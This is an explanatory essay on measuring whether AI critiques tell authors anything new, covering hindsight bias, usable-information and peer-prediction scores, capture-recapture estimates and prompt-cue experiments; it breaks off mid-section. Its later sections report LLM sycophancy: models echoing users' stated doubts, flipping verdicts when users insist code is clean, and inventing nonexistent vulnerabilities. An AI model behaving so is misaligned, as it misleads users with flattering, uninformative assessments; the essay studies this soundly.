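# Does AI critique tell people anything new about their own work?

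## What counts as telling someone something new

AI critique is the use of a large language model, a computer system that generates text, to find faults in a piece of work. Researchers ask for it on draft papers, programmers on code, students on essays and managers on plans, often before any other person has read them. A critique is a set of separate points, each naming a supposed flaw, and a critic is the model or person that produces it. A model's critique can include a flaw the author had never thought of, or it can consist mostly of worries she already had. If it confidently repeats her own suspicions, she may believe her work has had outside scrutiny when it has had very little.

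In an invented example, a doctoral student has written a paper about a program that detects fraudulent insurance claims. In her tests, it catches more fraud than an older program does. She worries that she tested it on only 180 claims and that the older program may be a weak baseline, meaning one that is too easy to beat. She mentions the small sample in her limitations paragraph but not the possibly weak baseline. She asks a model to criticise the draft, and it gives her six criticisms.

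One of the model's points is that the sample is small and the results may not generalise. The researcher suspected this flaw and the one in the baseline before she read the critique, so both are prior doubts. The sample is also a stated doubt, because she mentioned it in the draft she gave the model. The model's point about it is an echo, since it repeats her doubt without adding evidence for or against it. The point about the baseline is a confirmed doubt, because she had suspected something of the sort and now has a specific reason to believe it. The settings table in her draft shows that she adjusted her program over forty trial runs but left the older one at its default settings.

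The next point in the critique is a flaw she had never considered. She divided her data by claim and not by customer, so the same customers appear in both the training data and the test data, and her program may be recognising people instead of fraud. This is a new valid point because it is correct and matches none of her prior doubts. The remark that one chart lacks a unit on its vertical axis is also, strictly speaking, a new valid point, but it is trivial because fixing the chart would change nothing a reader concludes from the paper. A bare count of new valid points would give it the same weight as the shared customers. Another objection, that the paper has no error bars, is a false alarm (a report of a flaw the work does not have), because the error bars are in the appendix.

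The remaining point is that nearly all of the improvement comes from one of the four regions in the data. The student had felt uneasy whenever she looked at her results table but could not have said why. It is harder to decide whether this point is new to her than it is for the other five.

### Four baselines for novelty

Whether a point is new depends on what it is compared with. The baseline that matters most to the student is the set of doubts she already had. A point can also be new relative to what the draft and the prompt already contain, what other reviewers raise, or what the field knows. Suppose two colleagues read the same draft, and one complains about the sample while the other notices the shared customers. The correct, non-trivial points then compare with these baselines as follows.

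| Point | Her prior doubts | The draft and prompt | Her two colleagues | The field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Old | Old | Old | Old |
| Older program left at factory settings | Old | New as a criticism | New | Old as a type of flaw |
| Same customers in training and test data | New | New as a criticism | Old | Old as a type of flaw |
| Gain confined to one region | Sensed, not named | New as a criticism | New | New, if nobody has reported it |

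A study that compared the model's critique with the colleagues' comments would misclassify the middle rows. It would count the factory settings as new, although the student had suspected that problem for weeks, and the shared customers as overlap, although she hadn't known about them. Reviewers' silence is weak evidence about what an author suspects, because authors know where they took shortcuts and reviewers leave out much of what they notice.

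Judging newness against the draft is difficult for a different reason. A critic that sees only the draft must build its points from facts in the draft, so on a strict reading none of them are new. A more useful test is whether the draft already states the flaw. Her settings table contains the numbers that show the baseline is weak, but no sentence in the paper states that the comparison is unfair.

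Requiring a critique to tell the field something new is too strict for most purposes. Statisticians have long known that sharing cases between training and test data inflates results, but the student still needed to hear it. Critiques that regularly met this standard would amount to original research. Most published studies of AI critique instead use other reviewers or the text of the work as their baseline, because both leave written records. Few researchers record what the author suspected beforehand, so the results bear only indirectly on the student's question.

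### Where a model's points come from

A language model writes a critique one word fragment at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set the numbers behind that calculation by training the model on an enormous body of writing, including textbooks, published papers and arguments about code, and then by further training that rewards some answers over others. The model has no separate component for finding faults. It readily writes "the sample is small" because that phrase is likely to follow almost any empirical paper, whether or not the sample is too small for the claim.

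The submitted text supplies most of the specific material, such as the settings table in the student's draft. The prompt supplies instructions and, often, the user's own views. A model may repeat a doubt mentioned in the prompt only because of sycophancy, its tendency to fit its answer to what the user appears to believe or want. Training supplies general knowledge of how this type of work goes wrong. The point about shared customers probably came from training, because making it requires connecting an ordinary sentence about dividing the data with a known hazard.

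Tools widen the range of new things a model can tell a student. A model with a search engine can find a stronger competing program that the student never cited, and a model that can execute code can rerun the older program with better settings and report the result. That result is in neither the draft nor the prompt, and the student could only have guessed it. Many models can also generate long stretches of working before the final answer, or produce several candidate critiques and compare them. This extra computation adds no outside facts, but it lets the model check each point against the draft, which would have turned up the error bars in the appendix.

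A model can only infer a student's unstated doubts from hints in the text, such as a hedged sentence or a suspiciously short paragraph. A critique that matches one of these doubts is therefore worth more than one that matches a doubt she stated.

### Old doubts and unnamed doubts

Suppose the student thinks there is a 40% chance that her advantage would vanish against a properly adjusted rival, which is odds of 2 to 3. Suppose also that the evidence in the settings table is six times as likely to turn up if the flaw is serious as it is if the flaw is harmless. Multiplying the odds by six gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Although she already had the doubt, the critique has moved her from thinking the flaw somewhat unlikely to thinking it probable. By contrast, if the model would have repeated her worry about the sample whether or not the worry was sound, the multiplier is one, and her belief should not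 change.

Ranking can help in a similar way. An author with fifteen worries and a week before the deadline needs a good estimate of which one would sink the paper. Stating a doubt precisely also helps, because it shows the author what to test. "The baseline may be weak" is too vague for that, but after reading "the older program ran at factory settings," she can spend an afternoon tuning the program and rerunning the comparison. A critique can help in all these ways without raising a point the author had not thought of, so a measure that counted only new valid points would miss these benefits.

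The unease about the results table is neither clearly old nor clearly new information. Research on overconfidence suggests one way such unease could last. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether people bias their confidence in a chosen answer by trying to justify it, which includes focusing on evidence for it and disregarding evidence against it. An author who treated her own results that way could feel uneasy for months, with good reason, without finding the cause.

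On a strict reading, the point about the region is new, because the student had no particular flaw in mind. Her unease could equally have been about a typing error in the table. But she already sensed that something was wrong, so grouping this point with the one about shared customers would overstate what the model contributed. Such cases are better counted separately. This is hard in practice because, once she has read the point, she is likely to mistake her earlier vague feeling for knowledge of the precise flaw and report that she knew it all along.

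### Why asking afterwards is unreliable

An author who is asked whether a point was new has to recall what they thought before they read it, even though reading it has already changed their thinking. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) noted in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* that lay people judge research by asking themselves a similar question, whether they learned anything new from it or whether the results surprised them. People who learn how something turned out tend to overstate how much they had expected it, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

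The classic demonstration is Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. In one version, students who had no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, the group told an outcome rated it more likely than the group told none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

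Most of the endings in that experiment were false, and the effect appeared anyway, so a mistaken criticism could come to feel like an old suspicion just as a correct one could. The proportional rise also tended to be larger for outcomes that readers who weren't told the ending thought less likely. If critiques work the same way, the bias is strongest for the points that were most surprising.

The students' view of the evidence shifted as well. They rated the relevance of details on a seven-point scale, including the detail that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who were given no ending rated it 4.28, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. Similarly, when the fraud paper's author rereads her methods section after the critique, the sentence about dividing the data by claim may now stand out to her.

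Fischhoff's next experiment comes closer to asking "did you already know this?" He gave 80 students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had never seen it, a gap not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Another 94 students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points. A supervisor who reads the critique before deciding what the student already knew is in the same position.

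Those students were imagining a state of ignorance they had never been in. An author recalling her doubts is closer to the participants in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974). Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they estimated the chances of various events, such as his meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

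Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) report in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* that Slovic and Fischhoff found the same pattern for scientific results. Everyone read how an experiment was set up, and those who also saw its result found it less surprising than those who considered it only as a possibility. Asking participants to explain how the opposite result could have come about weakened the bias but did not remove it. Munnich and colleagues also describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong gave people the outcomes of 12 studies on teaching methods, some real and some reversed. Outcomes seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. A model's critique nearly always gives a fluent reason for each point, which, judging by Wong's experiment, would make the points feel less new.

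Studies disagree about the size of the effect. When Munnich and colleagues combined the two designs, first with 112 online workers and then with 166 psychology students, they found little sign of either bias. They suspect their procedure weakened the effect, since every participant had to explain an alternative outcome before rating the real one. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the 1975 work and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The same team repeated an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians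 and found no difference between the groups; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, the reverse of the usual bias, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards the outcome. "Did you already suspect this?" is a question about memory, so answers to it are prone to the error that persisted in that experiment. None of these studies used a critique of the participants' own work, but it is reasonable to infer from findings about battles and presidential visits that the bias also applies to a doctoral draft. Fischhoff's retrospect, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in fields as different as clinical diagnosis and patent evaluation,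 and adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

*For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an earlier essay by Fischhoff, has more practical advice. It suggests arguing that things could have turned out otherwise. Since even that seems inadequate, it also suggests going back to records from the time, such as a notebook of the stocks an investor considered before buying. Similarly, the student could list her doubts before she opens the critique.

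## Ways to measure how much a critique adds

Once the student has written down her doubts, a researcher can compare her list with the model's critique and count the correct points that appear only in the critique. This count doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is or how much the critique changes the doubts she already had. Information theory and decision theory offer measures that take these into account, though they are harder to apply.

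### Information about the flaws

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Someone waiting for a fair coin to land faces one bit of uncertainty, and someone who is already 99% sure of the outcome faces about 0.08 bits. To apply this to a critique, let F stand for the true flaws in a piece of work, W for the work itself, D for the author's prior doubts and C for the critique. What the critique adds is then the conditional mutual information

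I(F; C | D, W) = H(F | D, W) − H(F | C, D, W).

Here H(F | D, W) is a reader's uncertainty about the flaws when she knows the work and the doubts, and H(F | C, D, W) is her uncertainty once she has also read the critique.

The student with the weak baseline put the chance of a serious flaw at 40%, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If a critic would complain about the settings in 60% of papers where the flaw is serious and in 10% of papers where it is harmless, she should expect a complaint 30% of the time. A complaint raises her estimate to 80%, and silence lowers it to 23%. Her uncertainty afterwards averages 0.76 bits, so the critic supplies about 0.21 bits of information, even though it never raises anything she hadn't suspected.

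That calculation counts the settings table as new information for her, although it is in her own draft and so is part of W. The formula assumes a reader who has already drawn every conclusion that W and D allow. A critic that works only from the draft and common knowledge can add nothing for such a reader. For example, if a mathematical proof contains an invalid step, the step's invalidity follows logically from the text of the proof. H(F | W) is then zero, both terms in the formula are zero, and every critic scores zero, including one that finds an error the author had missed for a year. By this standard, only facts from outside the work count, such as a competing program that the model finds with a search engine.

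Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix the definition by limiting the reader's computing power. In Shannon's theory, for example, an encrypted message holds as much information about its subject as the plain text does, because unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But decryption makes the subject far easier for any real reader to predict, and in that sense computation creates usable information.

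Their definition represents the reader as a set V of prediction methods. Each method uses the available evidence to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and its penalty in each case is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true answer. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves. The usable information in a new piece of evidence is how much it reduces that uncertainty. If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the new evidence, so usable information is never negative. A critique can mislead a real author, so the measure describes only what she could gain from it.

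A measure of how much a critique adds needs to be conditional, with a baseline that includes the draft and the doubts its author already has. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one predictor on the baseline and the new material together, trains another on the baseline with zeros in place of the new material, and takes the difference in their performance. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies a conditional measure to a hate-speech dataset. The offensive words in a post gave the language model BERT 0.490 bits of information about the post's label. When BERT's input already included whether the post's tone was positive, negative or neutral, the words still added 0.482 bits, so hardly any of their information was redundant. If adding the author's doubts to the baseline reduced a critique's information by as little, nearly all of that information would be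 new to her.

*REV* (2022) applies the same idea to written explanations of an answer. Its baseline is a "vacuous" explanation, which joins the question and answer into a sentence without giving a reason. It scores an explanation only on the information it adds beyond that baseline. In a critique, the equivalent of a vacuous explanation is an echo.

Usable information suits the question about AI critique because it depends on the reader. The sentence about shared customers could add a lot for a doctoral student and nothing for a statistician who habitually checks for that fault. Usable information is hard to measure, however, because researchers would need many drafts with known flaws and recorded doubts. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks as examples accumulate, but a richer set of prediction methods requires more examples, and a person reading a scientific paper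 can draw on a very rich set.

### Scoring a critique against another review

Peer prediction doesn't require a list of true flaws. The economists Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can check. Each reviewer's pay depends on how well her report predicts another reviewer's report on the same item. The reasoning is that two people who read a paper carefully will notice some of the same things. The original scheme required knowing in advance how reviewers' reports are statistically related, which is feasible when each report is just "good" or "bad" but not when it is two pages of prose.

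Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) scores one review against another in four steps:

1. A model rewrites both reviews in a standard format, so that shared phrasing and paper summaries count for less.
2. A second model receives the first review, with an instruction to write its own judgments as the paper's other reviewer.
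3. The researchers don't let this model write freely. They run it through the actual second review, one word fragment at a time, and record the probability it gives to each fragment.
4. They add up the logarithms of those probabilities. A higher total means that the first review made the second one easier to predict.

A reviewer who has read only the abstract can still get some credit under GPPM, because knowing that a paper proposes a learning algorithm makes it easier to predict words like "training" in another review. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) addresses this by adding a synopsis, such as the abstract, to the prompt, so a review that only paraphrases the abstract no longer improves the prediction.

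In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) turned these payments into a measure of quality, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). GEM takes the log probability of the second review given the first and subtracts its log probability without the first. If the second review had a one-in-a-million chance without the first and a one-in-a-thousand chance with it, the score is the logarithm of 1,000, or about 10 bits. The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews. A variant, GEM-S, conditions both probabilities on a synopsis of the paper as well.

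| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| GPPM | log P(other review, given the critique) |
| GSPPM | log P(other review, given the critique and the synopsis) |
| GEM | log P(other review, given the critique) − log P(other review) |
| GEM-S | log P(other review, given the critique and the synopsis) − log P(other review, given the synopsis) |

Lu and colleagues tested their scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, and on Yelp restaurant reviews. The average GPPM score fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or swapped in a review of something else. They then replaced human ICLR reviews with reviews by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Over 500 comparisons, GPPM fell by an average of 2.9 points for GPT-4 and 10.0 for GPT-3.5, while GSPPM fell by 5.4 and 9.2 respectively. The two scores use different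 scales, but the drop for GPT-4 was much larger relative to its spread under GSPPM.

Even so, the scores are not very informative about any single review. The differences between the human and GPT-4 reviews' scores had a standard deviation of 20.5 under GPPM and 14.7 under GSPPM. Lu and colleagues report that the differences are roughly normal, which implies that the human review outscored GPT-4's in about 56% of comparisons under GPPM and 64% under GSPPM. The test also relies on the untested assumption that the human reviews were better.

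GEM has some independent support. Students in a graduate machine learning class wrote about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and an instructor graded each review A, B or C. GEM's rank correlation with those grades was 0.43 and GEM-S's was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Asking GPT-4o to mark each review directly did slightly better, at 0.54, but its marks were easier to inflate. When Xu and colleagues replaced real ICLR reviews with ones that a model had invented from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's marks rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM fell by 0.19 and GEM-S by 0.57. Padding reviews with meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's marks but not GEM's scores. This resistance depends on which model does the initial rewriting. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o in that role, padding raised GEM's scores too, and the correlation with the instructor's grades dropped to 0.27.

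The most direct evidence on echoes comes from a variant of GEM-S. Xu and colleagues extended the synopsis to include the strengths and weaknesses stated in the paper itself, then scored human reviews of ICLR 2023 papers and reviews by 20 models. Under GEM, and under GEM-S with the abstract alone, several large models beat the human average. Once the synopsis included the authors' own statements, human reviewers scored highest. GPT-4o's score fell from 20.1 under GEM to 7.6 with the abstract and 2.8 with the authors' statements, a total drop of 86%. The drop was 73% when a smaller model computed the probabilities, so its exact size depends on the model used for scoring. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models retrieve the limitations authors admit to, while human reviewers don't bother to repeat them.

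This comes close to measuring how much a critique repeats doubts the authors have already stated, but the synopsis contains only what they chose to publish. An extension that neither team tests would replace the synopsis with the author's private list of doubts. The score would be the log probability of the other review given the critique, the doubts and the abstract, minus its log probability given only the doubts and the abstract. Points the author already suspected would then add almost nothing to the score, whether or not she had told anyone. It would be the first score of this family to measure how much of a critique is new to the author.

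It would inherit a weakness from the other measures because it treats another reviewer's opinion as the truth. A model gets no credit for spotting the shared customers if the reviewer missed them, and it gets credit for a mistaken complaint if the reviewer makes the same mistake. Xu and colleagues warn that if reviewers all submit text from one model, that model may get the highest score. This concern is now more practical because *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a GEM-like difference of log probabilities as a reward for training models. For the student's purposes, a list of flaws that experts have confirmed would be a better reference than a peer review.

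### Information that changes a decision

All these scores measure information whether or not the author can use it. The value of information measures only how much it improves a decision. Suppose the student's deadline is tonight. She will lose ten weeks if she submits and the baseline flaw is serious, or five weeks if she holds the paper back to check. At a 40% chance of a serious flaw, she would lose four weeks on average by submitting, so she should submit. With the critic from the earlier example, she would hold back after a complaint and submit after silence, which lowers her average loss to 3.1 weeks and makes the critique worth 0.9 weeks. If she would lose nine weeks by holding back, she would submit whatever the critic wrote, so the same 0.21 bits would save her no time.

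Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) build a general measure on this idea in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. It is the payoff a perfectly rational person could reach using both a human's decisions and an AI's predictions, minus the payoff they could reach with the human's decisions alone. The researchers tested it with 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. They compared two AIs that were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only the four features of each house that people could read, while the other also used two features that had been disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. By this measure, the AI that used all six features offered about 1.8 times as much information beyond people's own guesses as the other did.

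In practice the benefit was much more even. People cut their average error by 6.2 percentage points with the more complementary AI and by 6.0 with the other. The gap widened, to 6.9 against 5.3, when the display highlighted the features where the AI's predictions added information that people had missed. Guo and colleagues found a larger shortfall in data on spotting faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%. An author who receives a critique with three new valid points may likewise use only one of them.

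A point can be new but trivial, like the one about the axis unit, or valuable without being new, like the one that confirmed the student's doubt about the baseline. Guo and colleagues infer what people know from what they decide, so they can't distinguish a doubt the student had but never acted on from one she never had. If a critique gets her to retune the older program, their measure counts the full improvement as the critique's contribution, even if she already suspected it needed retuning.

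A critique that repeats what someone already knows can even do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of AI advice as the value of the advice and the person's own knowledge together, minus the value of her knowledge alone. With a logarithmic penalty for wrong beliefs, this is exactly the conditional mutual information from the start of the section. Amin and colleagues then model people who treat advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts they already have. Suppose the student has studied her settings table and raised her estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 40% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A critique based on the same table should leave her there. If she counts it as new evidence that is six times as likely when there is a serious flaw, she goes to 24 to 1, or 96%. Amin and colleagues prove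 that when the advice overlaps enough with what the person knows, this double counting can make her decisions worse than having no advice. Their proof assumes that people make this error, but experiments have found people making it, and a critique that confidently repeats what they know seems likely to cause it.

### Listing the doubts first

A direct measurement of novelty needs no information theory. It needs records from before the critique, and people to compare them:

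1. The author writes down every flaw she suspects, with a rough probability and a note of how much each would matter, and hands the list to the researchers.
2. The critic receives the work without the list and returns its points.
3. A matcher who doesn't know which list is whose decides which entries name the same flaw.
4. A third party who is equally blind judges which entries are correct and which are trivial.
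5. A control group of other authors, chosen at random, also list their doubts. They then spend the same amount of time rereading their own work without a critique and write down anything else they find.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends a similar design for medicine. Hospitals would record a doctor's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then score both against a reference standard. In each case, both are right, only the model is wrong, only the doctor is wrong, or both are wrong. The cases where only the doctor is wrong show the model's "rescue potential", which corresponds to the new valid points in a critique. The proposal adds a second round in which doctors work with the model, because the first round cannot show whether they would accept its correct diagnosis over their own.

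Listing her paper's problems before reading the critique protects an author's list from hindsight bias. But if she hurries, she may leave out problems she knows about, and any that the critic raises will be wrongly counted as new to her. Giving her fifteen minutes and a prompt for each part of the paper would help. Vague entries such as "baseline?" and "statistics?" cause the opposite error, because almost any criticism will match one of them, even if it is new to her. A workable rule is to count two entries as a full match only if the same check would settle both, and to count separately the points that make a vague doubt specific. The matcher should also see both lists in the same style, since otherwise it is easy to tell the model's entries from the author's. In large studies, researchers often use another model to do the matching, which introduces its own errors.

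The control group matters because some of the benefit attributed to a critique may come from rereading the draft. An author who has just listed her doubts and then rereads her draft for half an hour will probably notice something, with or without AI. Guo and colleagues gave everyone an AI prediction in the second round of their house-price experiment, so their results can be used to compare the two AIs but not to estimate how much people would have improved by reconsidering on their own.

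Suppose an author lists eight doubts that turn out to be valid. The AI makes 12 points, of which nine are valid, and six of those nine match her list.

| Valid flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 6 |
| Only on the author's list | 2 |
| Only in the AI's critique | 3 |
| On neither list | Unknown |

The critique contains three new valid points, which make up 25% of all its points and a third of its valid ones. Half of its points repeat what she already suspected, and a quarter are false alarms. Together, she and the AI have found 11 distinct flaws. If authors in the control group find an average of one more valid flaw by rereading their work, the critique's advantage over rereading is two flaws rather than three.

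The six matches may still be useful. The critic never saw her list, so a match is some evidence that a doubt is sound, unless the draft revealed her doubt. If she records new probabilities after reading the critique, researchers can compare them with her earlier ones to see whether she moved towards the truth on the doubts she already had.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The empty cell in the table is the number of flaws on neither list. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If three quarters of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably took about three quarters of all the fish. In the example, the AI found six of the author's eight flaws. If it also found three quarters of the flaws in the whole work, its nine valid points imply a total of 12. The general formula,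 known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 8 × 9 / 6 = 12,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of matches. With 11 flaws already found, the estimate leaves one undiscovered. A version for small samples, Chapman's, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 11.9.

Software engineers have used this method, capture-recapture, on inspections of documents and code since 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Its first users in inspections had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested it more rigorously on requirements documents that software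 professionals at NASA had inspected, including a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 known defects. An author and one AI would count as only two inspectors, and in this test no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four. With so few, the estimates could be far too low.

The estimates run low because the formula assumes that the critic is no more likely to find a flaw the author has found than one she has missed. A critic that mirrors the author breaks this assumption. Suppose the work has 18 flaws and the author has found eight. An independent critic that finds nine, half of the total, should match about four of hers, and the formula then gives the right answer. If the critic is guided by her hedged sentences and her limitations paragraph, more of its nine points will match hers, and the estimate will fall below 18.

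| Matches | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

With six matches, the estimate is one hidden flaw when there are really seven. With eight matches, the critic has added only one flaw and the estimate is zero hidden flaws. The author therefore gets the most reassurance when the critic has found the fewest flaws she missed.

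The table also shows how much the estimate depends on the matcher. If the matcher finds five matches instead of six, the estimated total rises from 12 to 14.4. Ecologists have the same problem when they misidentify an animal and count one that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links inside a computer-checked proof, compares its matcher's mistakes to these "ghost individuals".

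The estimated total can be too low even if the critic copies nothing, because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose the author and the AI each have an 80% chance of catching each of ten obvious flaws and a 10% chance of catching each of ten subtle ones. On average, each will find nine flaws, and about 6.5 of those will be found by both. The formula then gives about 12.5 flaws when there are 20. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates in software work to assumptions that real inspections don't fully satisfy, and propose a correction based on experience with earlier inspections.

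Detecting dependence between two lists takes at least one more list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* makes this point about hospital records, where the doctors who code a case for the hospital often also report it to a disease register. Further runs of the same model are a poor choice for the extra list. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), eight readings by one model raised the share of faulty programs it flagged from 10.7% to 30.0%, but 57 of 110 faulty programs went unflagged in all 20 readings by models from three families. A colleague who reads the draft without its limitations paragraph is more likely to produce a list with different omissions.

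## Experiments that vary what the user says they suspect

A researcher can run a simple experiment by giving a model the same draft with and without its limitations paragraph, so that only the stated doubts change. If the two critiques differ more than critiques from two identical requests would, the stated doubts caused the difference.

If the student with the fraud-detection paper says she suspects her sample is too small, a model will probably complain about the sample more often than if she only asks what is wrong with her draft. The extra complaints might still be useful, because a hint can lead the model to examine something it would otherwise have skipped. They are informative if they appear mainly when the sample really is too small, but not if they appear just as often when it is large enough.

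Most experiments of this kind use tasks with a known right answer, not critiques of a user's own draft. They compare the same model's answers to differently worded requests. This measures how far a model's answers shift toward the user's view, and only indirectly how much of a critique would be new to the user.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the student thinks there is a 50% chance that her sample is too small, and tells the model so. The model confirms her doubt 90% of the time when the sample is too small and 80% of the time when it isn't. A confirmation is then only 1.125 times as likely if she is right, so her even odds become 1.125 to 1, or about 53%. A second model, which isn't told about her doubt, flags the sample size in 50% of papers where it is a real flaw and in 5% of papers where it isn't. Its criticism is ten times as likely if the flaw is real, so her even odds become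 10 to 1, or about 91%.

| | Critic that knows her doubt | Critic that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the flaw when it is real | 90% | 50% |
| Raises the flaw when it isn't | 80% | 5% |
| Her estimate if the critic raises it | 53% | 91% |
| Her estimate if the critic doesn't | 33% | 34% |
| Average information supplied | 0.014 bits | 0.21 bits |

The first critic catches far more real flaws than the second, so it would score higher if only detections counted. But it provides about a fourteenth as much information, because it raises the flaw almost regardless of whether the flaw is there. Its disagreement is more useful to her than its agreement, but it disagrees only 15% of the time.

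A hint from the user can make the critic better at detecting a flaw, which widens the gap between its detections and its false alarms. It can also make the critic more likely to report the flaw whether or not it is there, which raises both by the same amount. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes work without the flaw.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on computer security in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could exploit) and 435 harmless counterparts. They kept the code the same and varied a sentence or two around it. In separate sets of prompts, they described the programmer as a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, changed the wording of the task, or reported that an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable".

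Of these variations, the report of an earlier analysis is closest to a user stating a doubt. When the reported result was "vulnerable" instead of "safe", Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the real vulnerabilities but also flagged 32 points more of the harmless code. Llama 3.3's detections rose by 41 points and its false alarms by 45, while GPT-5.2's detections fell by 9 points and its false alarms by 11. The wording of the task had the most consistent effect. All eight models flagged more code when asked for "potential violations" of security guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed the guidelines.

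Over all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, each additional percentage point in the detection rate came with 0.99 points in the false alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob. Under every cue, between 49% and 55% of the models' flags were correct. Half of the code was vulnerable, so a reader who began at 50% would have stayed close to 50% after seeing a flag, roughly where the student ends up after the first critic's confirmation. With a neutral prompt, the gap between detection and false alarm rates was about as small for most models, so leaving out the cue did not make them like the second critic.

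Some of the additional detections were not real. GPT-5.2 judged nine vulnerable pieces of code safe under a neutral prompt but flagged them when the prompt named a senior security engineer as the programmer. It identified the actual vulnerability in only two of the nine and part of it in two more, and in the other five it described a problem that didn't exist. A user who asked only for a verdict would count all nine as successes.

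The reports of earlier analyses moved verdicts by 17 points on average for vulnerabilities that require tracing what a program does, and by 10 points for those with an obvious signature. This is a problem for authors because the flaws they have missed are more likely to be of the first type. Shahriar and colleagues did not test sycophancy, the effect of a user's own stated belief, because automated code checks rarely include such a statement.

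### Users who say the code is clean

In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) varied what the user claimed to believe about the code. A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as a class that does too many jobs. They gave 700 code samples, about 18% of which had a smell, to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. A neutral prompt asked how severe the smell was. In three biased prompts, the user insisted that there was none. In one, the user was "100% confident" that the code was clean and asked the model to confirm it by answering "none".

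The models changed their answers in about 40% to 72% of cases, but most of the changes behind the top figure removed false alarms. That figure comes from Qwen's results on a code smell called feature envy, in which a piece of code relies too heavily on another class. Qwen answered "none" for all 175 samples under the biased prompts, so its flip rate of 72.6% implies that it had reported the smell in 127 of them under the neutral prompt. The dataset contained only 42 real examples, so at least 85 of those 127 reports were wrong.

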